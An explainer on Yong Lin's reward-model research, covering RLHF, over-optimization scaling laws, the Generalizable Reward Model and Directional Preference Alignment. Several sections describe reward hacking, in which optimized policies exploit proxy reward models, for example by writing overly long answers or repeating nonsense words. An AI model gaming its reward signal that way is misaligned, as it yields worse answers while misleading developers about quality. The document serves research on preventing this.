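# Yong Lin's work on generalizable reward models and multi-objective preference alignment

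## What problems in preference training did Yong Lin work on?

Yong Lin is a machine-learning researcher who coauthored two 2024 methods for training language models on human preferences. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) is a way to train the automatic judge that this training relies on, so that the judge stays accurate on unfamiliar text. Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) lets a user state in numbers how a model should trade one quality of an answer against another, such as helpfulness against length. Both methods change parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

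### How RLHF works

After its initial training, a language model predicts the next word of a text. Developers want answers that are useful, honest and of a sensible length, but nobody can write those goals down as a formula for a computer to optimize. Developers therefore use preference data as a proxy for what people want, according to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers. Then they collect preference pairs. A person reads a prompt $x$ with two answers and marks one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$.

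From many such pairs, developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

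The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31, so a wrongly ranked pair changes the model more than a correctly ranked one. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, so rewards have no natural zero and are meaningful only relative to each other.

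The last step uses the reward model to improve the policy, which is the language model that produces the answers. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling: generate $n$ answers, score them all and keep the top one. This leaves the policy's weights alone. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, does change them. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, the paper that introduced GRM, write the quantity that PPO maximizes as

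$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{PPO}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the trained policy has moved from the SFT model it started as, and $\eta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on. Best-of-n sampling also changes the distribution of answers, with a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

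### A reward model that optimization can exploit

During this last step, the policy learns what people want only through the reward model. A reward model trained on limited data will score some answers wrongly, especially ones that are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different source or kind of text than the training data. Optimization makes these errors more harmful because it steers the policy toward high-scoring answers, whether or not the scores are deserved. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking.

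The effect was familiar but poorly measured until Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found an affordable way to track it. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of optimization costs too much, so the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

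It rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, with $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at up to $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it a real prediction and not only a fit. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a different formula, $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

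Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy leaving the region where the proxy's training data lay. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both followed a bell curve, the gold score would still rise, at half the speed of the proxy score. They use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization would carry the policy to lengths where longer is no longer better. In other experiments with the same setup, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one was preferable.

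Larger proxies and more data both helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much fresh data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage without raising the peak gold score, and raising the peak requires a better reward model.

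The experiment uses a gold reward model in place of people, so it cannot detect cases where the labels don't match what people want. Its designers acknowledge this limitation.

A follow-up from MIT puts a number on how much extra data buys. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain in true reward obeys

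$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are candidates for a given prompt. The second term in the minimum comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $2M$ draws from a bell curve beats the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm. Moving further from the starting policy than about $\log(pM)$ therefore earns nothing and risks over-optimization.

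Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the best gold reward reached, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

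Collecting more preference pairs is therefore an expensive solution, but other methods may still work. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparisons give no information about an answer that appears in none of them. Real reward models do generalize from one answer to another, and GRM tries to improve how well they do it. Yang and colleagues' practical reasons for this approach are that bigger reward models and more data are not always available, and that the popular alternative of training several reward models and combining their scores takes a lot of computing power. GRM uses one reward model and the same data, and trains the model to keep generating text while it learns to score answers.

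Such attempts are easy to misjudge because reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs they rank correctly, while developers care about the policy that training finally produces. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls accuracy on such tests "a proxy for a proxy".

### One score for people who disagree

Lin also worked on the limits of what a single score can express. Unlike over-optimization, this problem would remain even if the reward model were perfect.

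If 70% of people firmly prefer a long answer to a short one and 30% just as firmly prefer the short one, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability of preferring the long answer is 0.7. The long answer then scores higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If everybody instead has the same faint preference for the long answer and picks it 70% of the time, the gap is again 0.85. The reward model's scores therefore don't distinguish divided preferences from weak shared ones, and more data would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. Best-of-n sampling then picks the long answer for everyone, and PPO pushes the policy the same way.

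Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced DPA in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. Their main criticism of ordinary RLHF is that a single score ranks all answers from worst to best, while a diverse group of people may not share any such ranking. They argue that, in practice, training aligns the model with an "average-user" preference, which can be unfair to groups underrepresented in the data. Their recurring example is that models trained by RLHF to be helpful tend to become wordy, while many users want short, helpful answers.

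Researchers disagree about how much is lost by serving the average. One measure is distortion, the factor by which users' average satisfaction under RLHF falls short of the best achievable average. Golz and colleagues showed in 2025 that distortion can grow exponentially with a parameter of the Bradley–Terry model when users differ. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a score can get. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the paper's subtitle.

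That defence only partly answers the complaint behind DPA. A policy can do well on average and still give the 30% the wrong answer every time, and no single policy can avoid this without some information about who is asking. DPA provides that information by putting the user's preference into the prompt as numbers.

Response length is part of both problems. Gao and colleagues treat it as a misleading cue that a reward model may overvalue. For Wang and colleagues, it is also a matter of taste, on which reasonable users differ. A more accurate reward model would help with the misleading cue but not with the difference in taste.

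### Lin's career and share in the work

Lin studied out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization more broadly before he worked on reward models. A typical question in that field is whether a diagnostic system trained on one hospital's data will work on another hospital's patients. After several years as a machine-learning engineer at Alibaba, he began a PhD in 2020 in Tong Zhang's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). HKUST scheduled the defence of his thesis, *Learning Under Distributional Shift*, for 1 December 2023.

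Much of Lin's thesis, *Learning under distributional shift*, is about invariant risk minimization, a method meant to keep only the features that predict the right label in every setting and discard spurious ones, which predict it only in some. Lin showed that the method reduces to ordinary training when a model overfits, and that finding the stable features is generally impossible unless the data are already divided into environments. The thesis also examines why ensembles, groups of separately trained models working together, do well on unfamiliar data even though each member relies on spurious features. Lin's explanation is that the members rely on many different spurious features, so each feature has less influence on the result.

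Preference training involves closely related problems. In the example from Gao and colleagues, answer length is a spurious feature. Optimizing a policy also moves its answers away from the reward model's training data. Before the two 2024 methods, Lin had studied another side effect of RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made a 3-billion-parameter language model markedly worse at standard language tasks. This loss of earlier abilities is known as the alignment tax.

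Lin co-wrote both the GRM and DPA papers. The DPA paper has eight authors, and the first three, Haoxiang Wang, Lin and Wei Xiong, contributed equally. Rui Yang led the GRM paper, followed in author order by Ruomeng Ding, Lin, Huan Zhang and Tong Zhang. Only Yang, Lin and Tong Zhang worked on both.

In 2024 Lin moved to Princeton University as a postdoctoral fellow and turned mainly to theorem proving. He led Goedel-Prover, which trains language models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Unlike the reward model used in RLHF, a proof checker does not have to be learned from preferences. Lin also continued to work on reward models. ML Anthology's *Lin, Yong* page lists both the second version of Goedel-Prover and a 2026 conference paper, with Noam Razin as first author, on why language models make poor implicit reward models, which compute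 an answer's score from the probabilities the language model gives it.

Lin has since left academia. His postdoc ended in 2025, and he first joined the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and now works at Meta TBD, according to the *Current Members* page of Danqi Chen Lab, one of the Princeton groups he worked with. TBD Lab is the part of Meta Superintelligence Labs that works on large language models (The Next Web, 2026). Lin seems to have given no public talks or interviews about reward models or preferences, so his views on them are known only from his writing, nearly all of it with coauthors.

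## How does the Generalizable Reward Model work?

GRM is a language model with two output layers, one for scoring answers and one for predicting text. Yang and colleagues kept the text-prediction layer because ordinary reward-model training can damage useful features the language model has already learned.

### How a new output layer distorts old features

A language model turns text into hidden states, the internal vectors from which its language-model head computes next-word probabilities. To make a reward model, developers usually replace that head with a reward head, which computes a score instead. The reward head starts with random weights, and training adjusts it and the hidden states together.

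In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed why this can go wrong. They proved that training a simple linear network changes its features only along directions that occur in the training data. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the components of an unfamiliar input that lie in other directions, where the features have not changed. Stopping the training early does not solve the problem.

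They also tested ten image-recognition datasets. On familiar data, training the whole network gave 85% accuracy on average, against 83% for training only the head on frozen features. On unfamiliar data, training only the head did better, with 66% against 59%. Their remedy was to train the head first and then the whole network, which beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points on unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues chose a different remedy and did not include this one among their baselines.

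The researchers tested whether the problem arises in preference training. They trained reward models on 8,000 preference pairs and tested them on HHH-Alignment, a dataset about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data. GRM ranked 71.9% of pairs correctly, a model with frozen features 68.8%, and an ordinary reward model 65.1%. On familiar data, the ordinary model beat the frozen one by 66.1% to 62.2%. As with images, ordinary training did better than freezing the features on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data.

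Other results weaken this evidence. On MT-Bench, a second unfamiliar dataset, the ordinary and frozen models nearly tied, at 67.7% and 67.6%. With 40,000 or more pairs, the ordinary model did better on both datasets. Distortion seems to matter most when preference data are scarce.

### Two heads and one combined loss

GRM keeps the original language-model head and adds a reward head beside it. Both read the same hidden states. Training minimizes

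$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRM}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is a text-generation loss on the language-model head and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the scores. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.01 by default. The default reward head has two layers with 1,024 units between them. For a simpler variant with a single linear layer, Yang and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.001$ worked better.

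The method regularizes hidden states indirectly, since no term in the loss directly penalizes changes to them. If an update helps the reward head but makes the hidden states less useful for predicting text, the text-generation loss increases, which discourages such updates.

Yang and colleagues tried three text-generation losses. The first comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

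$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the language-model head gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It requires the original model's probabilities as well, which takes extra memory, so the second version drops $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and compares the two answers' current probabilities. The third version ignores the rejected answer and only makes the chosen one more probable, as SFT does:

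$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c|x)\big)$$

SFT is the cheapest of the three and gave the most stable results, so Yang and colleagues made it the default.

Suppose the reward head scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, which gives a reward loss of 0.313. Suppose also that the chosen answer has a log-probability of −50, a plausible value for a few dozen words. Then $\beta\log\pi = -5$, the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(-5) \approx 5.007$, and the total is

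$$0.99 \times 0.313 + 0.01 \times 5.007 \approx 0.36$$

The text-generation loss has only a mild influence. Raising an answer's log-probability from −50 to −40 makes the answer about 22,000 times more probable but lowers the total loss by only 0.01. Widening the score gap from one point to two lowers the total loss by 0.18.

The sigmoid in the SFT loss is unusual, since standard SFT minimizes $-\log\pi(y_c|x)$. Yang and colleagues used the sigmoid so that all three losses could share one value of $\alpha$. It makes little practical difference, because $-\log\sigma(z)$ is almost equal to $-z$ when $z$ is well below zero. GRM's default is therefore close to standard SFT with a weight of $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$.

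### Where the text-generation losses come from

Yang and colleagues derive these losses from a contest between the reward model and a policy that exploits it. The reward model's parameters $\theta$ solve

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \gamma\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

The inner maximum is the highest reward any policy could get from this reward model, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of this maximum. If the reward model gives some strange answer an undeserved high score, the maximum grows, so training penalizes the error even if the answer appears in none of the preference pairs.

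The best policy for the inner problem has a known formula:

$$\pi^*_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z_\theta(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z_\theta(x)$$

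Substituting this into the inner problem gives a maximum value of $\beta\log Z_\theta(x)$, averaged over prompts. Yang and colleagues omit the $\beta$ in one line of their derivation but restore it in the next, so this does not affect the result.

Computing $Z_\theta(x)$ is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer. The objective also has no minimum as it stands. The reward loss depends only on differences between rewards, so subtracting a constant from all of them leaves that loss unchanged while lowering the inner maximum without limit.

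Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, had already met both obstacles when training policies. They fix the zero point with a calibration policy, a fixed source of answers whose average reward must be zero. Since $\log Z_\theta(x)$ depends only on the prompt, one can average the formula for it over any answers, including those of the calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The reward then averages out, and the inner maximum becomes

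$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi^*_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The reference model is fixed during training, so minimizing this expression makes the calibration answers more probable under $\pi^*_\theta$. If the calibration answers are the chosen answers in the preference data, the result is an SFT loss.

Yang and colleagues derive the DPO loss differently. They split off a share of the ordinary reward loss and replace the rewards in it with the formula above. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\log Z_\theta(x)$ cancels. This leaves the DPO loss, which therefore restates the reward loss, whereas the SFT loss protects against a policy that exploits the reward model. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why SFT worked better in their experiments.

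*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a toy case. There are three possible answers, A, B and C. C is the worst, and A is preferred to B in the only training pair. A policy can minimize the DPO loss by giving B zero probability, even if it splits the rest equally between A and C. Adding an SFT loss on A moves all the probability to A.

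### Where the theory stops

The derivation requires the chosen answers to have an average reward of zero, but nothing in GRM's training enforces this. In theory, subtracting one constant from every score would meet the condition without changing any ranking. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the condition by measuring how much a policy improves on the calibration policy. This improvement stays the same when all the rewards for a prompt change by the same amount.

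A more serious gap between the derivation and GRM is that Yang and colleagues replace $\pi^*_\theta$ with GRM's language-model head. In the derivation, the reward model fully determines $\pi^*_\theta$, so making a chosen answer more probable necessarily changes the rewards. GRM's language-model head has its own weights and is linked to the reward head only through the hidden states, so it can make the chosen answers more probable while the reward head still overvalues the same bad answers. The derivation therefore motivates GRM's loss but does not guarantee that GRM resists exploitation.

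Liu and colleagues do prove a guarantee for a method that starts from the same kind of contest but trains a policy. The policy's shortfall in true reward, relative to any policy that the preference data cover well, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. Their practical method can use the exact link between rewards and policies because it has no separate reward head.

### What the ablations suggest

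Yang and colleagues varied the parts of GRM one at a time, and the weight $\alpha$ mattered most. On HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, both $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ did worse than values in between. A deeper reward head raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others.

They also replaced the text-generation loss. One variant trained the language-model head on ordinary pretraining text from web pages, books and scientific papers, using as many samples as there were preference pairs. Another, which they call positive regularization, had no language-model head and rewarded high scores for the chosen answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on HHH-Alignment.

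| Reward model | 40,000 training pairs | 400,000 training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| GRM with default SFT loss | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| GRM with standard SFT loss, α = 0.001 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| GRM with standard SFT loss, α = 0.005 | 72.4 | 77.6 |
| GRM with pretraining text | 74.5 | 79.2 |
| Positive regularization | 70.0 | 75.0 |

The two rows for standard SFT confirm that the weight matters and the sigmoid does not. With a weight of 0.001, the results are close to the default's. With a weight five times as large and 40,000 pairs, most of the gain disappears.

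According to the derivation, GRM's loss should make chosen answers more probable. A simpler explanation is that GRM works by preserving the language model's features. The pretraining result favours the simpler explanation, because with 400,000 pairs, web pages and books helped almost as much as chosen answers. Positive regularization barely helped, which also favours this explanation, because it follows the derivation in raising the rewards of chosen answers but does little to preserve features. That test is imperfect, since positive regularization also leaves out the $Z_\theta$ term. With 40,000 pairs, however, chosen answers beat pretraining text by about four points, perhaps because they resemble the text that the reward model has to judge.

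### Why read the score from hidden states?

GRM's language-model head could in principle produce the score by itself. Any language model trained with DPO defines an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden states with a reward head. When GRM uses the DPO loss, it trains an explicit and an implicit reward model together, but only the reward head is used for scoring. Yong Lin coauthored two papers that support this choice, at least for some kinds of unfamiliar text.

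In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data. They used three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and three training datasets, and tested each reward model on data from its own source and from five others. On data from the same source, the two types were nearly tied, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of cases. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

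An implicit reward model can outperform an explicit one on familiar data but do worse on unfamiliar data. When Lin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments of chatbot conversations, the implicit version scored 75.3% on familiar data and the explicit version 71.7%. On unfamiliar data, the implicit version scored 66.3% and the explicit version 68.3%. The implicit model sometimes generalized better, however. After training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, the 2-billion-parameter implicit model averaged 60.1% on the RewardBench test suite, compared with 56.3% for the explicit one.

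The difference also affected the trained policies. In iterative DPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds with each type of reward model, starting from the same 2-billion-parameter policy, and measured how often judges preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4's, after correcting for length. The win rate rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit reward model and to 11.13% with the implicit one, so the gain with the explicit model was more than three times as large.

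### Why implicit reward models generalize differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to generate them. This refutes one proposed explanation for why implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones, which was that they must learn to generate good answers while explicit models only have to recognize them. To score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, an implicit model needs to make correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times more probable than before. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$, that factor is about 2.7. A model that generates the right answer once in a trillion attempts can therefore learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones every time and still almost never generate a correct one.

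They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter implicit model learned to distinguish valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to generate them.

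Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how the two types learn from a single preference pair. They assume for the analysis that the hidden states $h$ stay fixed. One training step on a pair then changes the explicit score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r}\rangle$$

The score rises if the new answer's hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. The exact words affect the score only through the hidden states, which tend to reflect meaning.

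For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a word in the new answer with a word in a training answer. Each pairing also compares hidden states, but multiplies the result by a coefficient that depends on the two words:

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\text{same word}] - p - q + s$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities the model gives each word at the other word's position, and $s$ measures how similar its next-word predictions are at the two positions. Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.5 each at both positions, so that $s$ is also 0.5. If the chosen answer contains "yes", the coefficient for another "yes" is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$, while the coefficient for "sure" is −0.5. Training the model to prefer "yes" can therefore lower the score of an answer that says "sure", even though the two mean the same thing.

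Razin and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. They trained reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, using phrases built around words such as "yes" and "no". They then tested the models on rephrased answers, with words such as "certainly" and "nope". Explicit models ranked every rephrased pair correctly. Implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

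The effect was smaller in more realistic tests, which let the hidden states change during training. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Reworded" means paraphrases and translations for the chat-trained models, and a different mathematics dataset for the mathematics-trained models.

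| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Reworded | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | New subject (mathematics, code) | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Reworded | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | New subject (chat, code) | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models handled new wording better, but implicit models did as well or better on new subjects. This qualifies the earlier finding that explicit models do better on unfamiliar data over 90% of the time. The unfamiliar data in that comparison were conversations, summaries and answers to questions, and none of the datasets was devoted to mathematics or code.

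Razin and colleagues also tested a reward model that scores an answer by the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. This model handled rewording about as well as the explicit models, so the weakness comes from scoring an answer by the probability of its own words, not from using probabilities in general. GRM avoids this weakness by using a reward head. Why implicit models sometimes do better on new subjects is still unexplained.

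## Does GRM generalize better and prevent over-optimization?

In the original tests, GRM ranked unfamiliar answers more accurately than an ordinary reward model, and policies were less able to exploit its errors. Other teams later found that GRM's ranking advantage depends on the language model it starts from, and that policies can over-optimize against it in some settings.

### The 2024 ranking tests

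Yang and colleagues trained reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, starting from a Gemma language model with 2 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and on two datasets not used in training, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

They compared GRM with an ordinary reward model and several common improvements to it. A margin loss pushes the two scores further apart when one answer is much better than the other. Label smoothing penalizes overconfident predictions. An ensemble averages the scores of three separately trained reward models. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs.

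| Reward model | Familiar, 400K | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Familiar, 40K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin loss | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM (default) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

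GRM gained more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, as expected from its design. On both unfamiliar datasets, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000. The ensemble was slightly ahead of GRM on MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs.

The gains on RewardBench, a test suite covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, were less even. With 40,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, GRM with a linear reward head scored 78.3%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. About six of those ten points came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing raised reasoning accuracy to 79.7% without any text-generation loss. Much of the reasoning gain may therefore not come from preserving the language model's features.

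Reasoning scores also varied widely among versions of GRM, from 51.2% to 77.0% with the 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 pairs. The lowest score came from a version with a linear reward head and the DPO loss without a reference model. That version's overall RewardBench score was 61.7%, below the ordinary model's 64.5%.

In their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 700,000 pairs. It scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model built from the same language model and data. It also outscored GPT-4, which got 85.9% when prompted to act as the judge. The researchers had too little computing power to test GRM on models above 10 billion parameters.

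### Harder benchmarks

RewardBench soon became less useful for telling good reward models apart. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) listed nine published reward models, six of which scored above 90% on RewardBench. The same nine averaged only 67% to 70% on RM-Bench, a newer benchmark that checks whether a reward model mistakes style for quality.

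RM-Bench has three levels of difficulty. In easy pairs, the better answer is the more detailed one. In normal pairs, both answers have the same style. In hard pairs, the better answer is concise and the worse one is detailed. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the nine models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 93.1 |
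| GRM, 3B | 89.9 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 69.3 | 90.9 |
| GRM, 8B | 83.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 68.2 | 87.0 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 92.0 |

Random guessing would give 50%, so most of these models usually choose the wrong answer when it is more detailed than the right one. The 3-billion-parameter GRM had the highest easy score of all nine models and the lowest hard score, which suggests a strong bias toward detail. The models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of GRM's loss, but it does show that the loss does not reliably remove this bias. A policy could exploit the bias by writing longer answers.

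### Can a policy exploit GRM?

Yang and colleagues tested for over-optimization using the gold-reward design that Gao and colleagues had introduced. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They used it to label 20,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 2 or 7 billion parameters on those pairs. The policy was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

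In the best-of-n test, the policy generated up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. The proxy model selected the answer it scored highest, and the gold model then scored that answer. At 405 answers, the KL divergence is about 5.

The gold scores of some rival proxies levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4 (about 150 answers per prompt), while their proxy scores kept rising. GRM's gold score rose throughout. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, it rose by about 1.5 in total, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model.

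PPO, which Yang and colleagues ran without a KL penalty, exploited the proxies more heavily. Gold scores began to fall early in training with the other proxies but kept rising with GRM. This is a demanding test of a reward model, but it doesn't show how much GRM would add to training that already uses a KL penalty.

The paper's sample answers illustrate over-optimization. One user asked how to launch a simple diamond-shaped kite in a light wind. The policy trained against the ordinary reward model summarized the conversation and recommended that "the human" do some research. Another policy, trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models, repeated nonsense words over and over. The policy trained against GRM gave instructions for flying the kite.

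Yang and colleagues then repeated the tests after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 25% of the training pairs, citing estimates that 20% to 30% of human preference labels are noisy. Over-optimization became worse for most proxies, while GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 without a significant fall. Random swaps don't reproduce consistent human errors, such as favouring longer answers, which would all push the reward model in the same direction.

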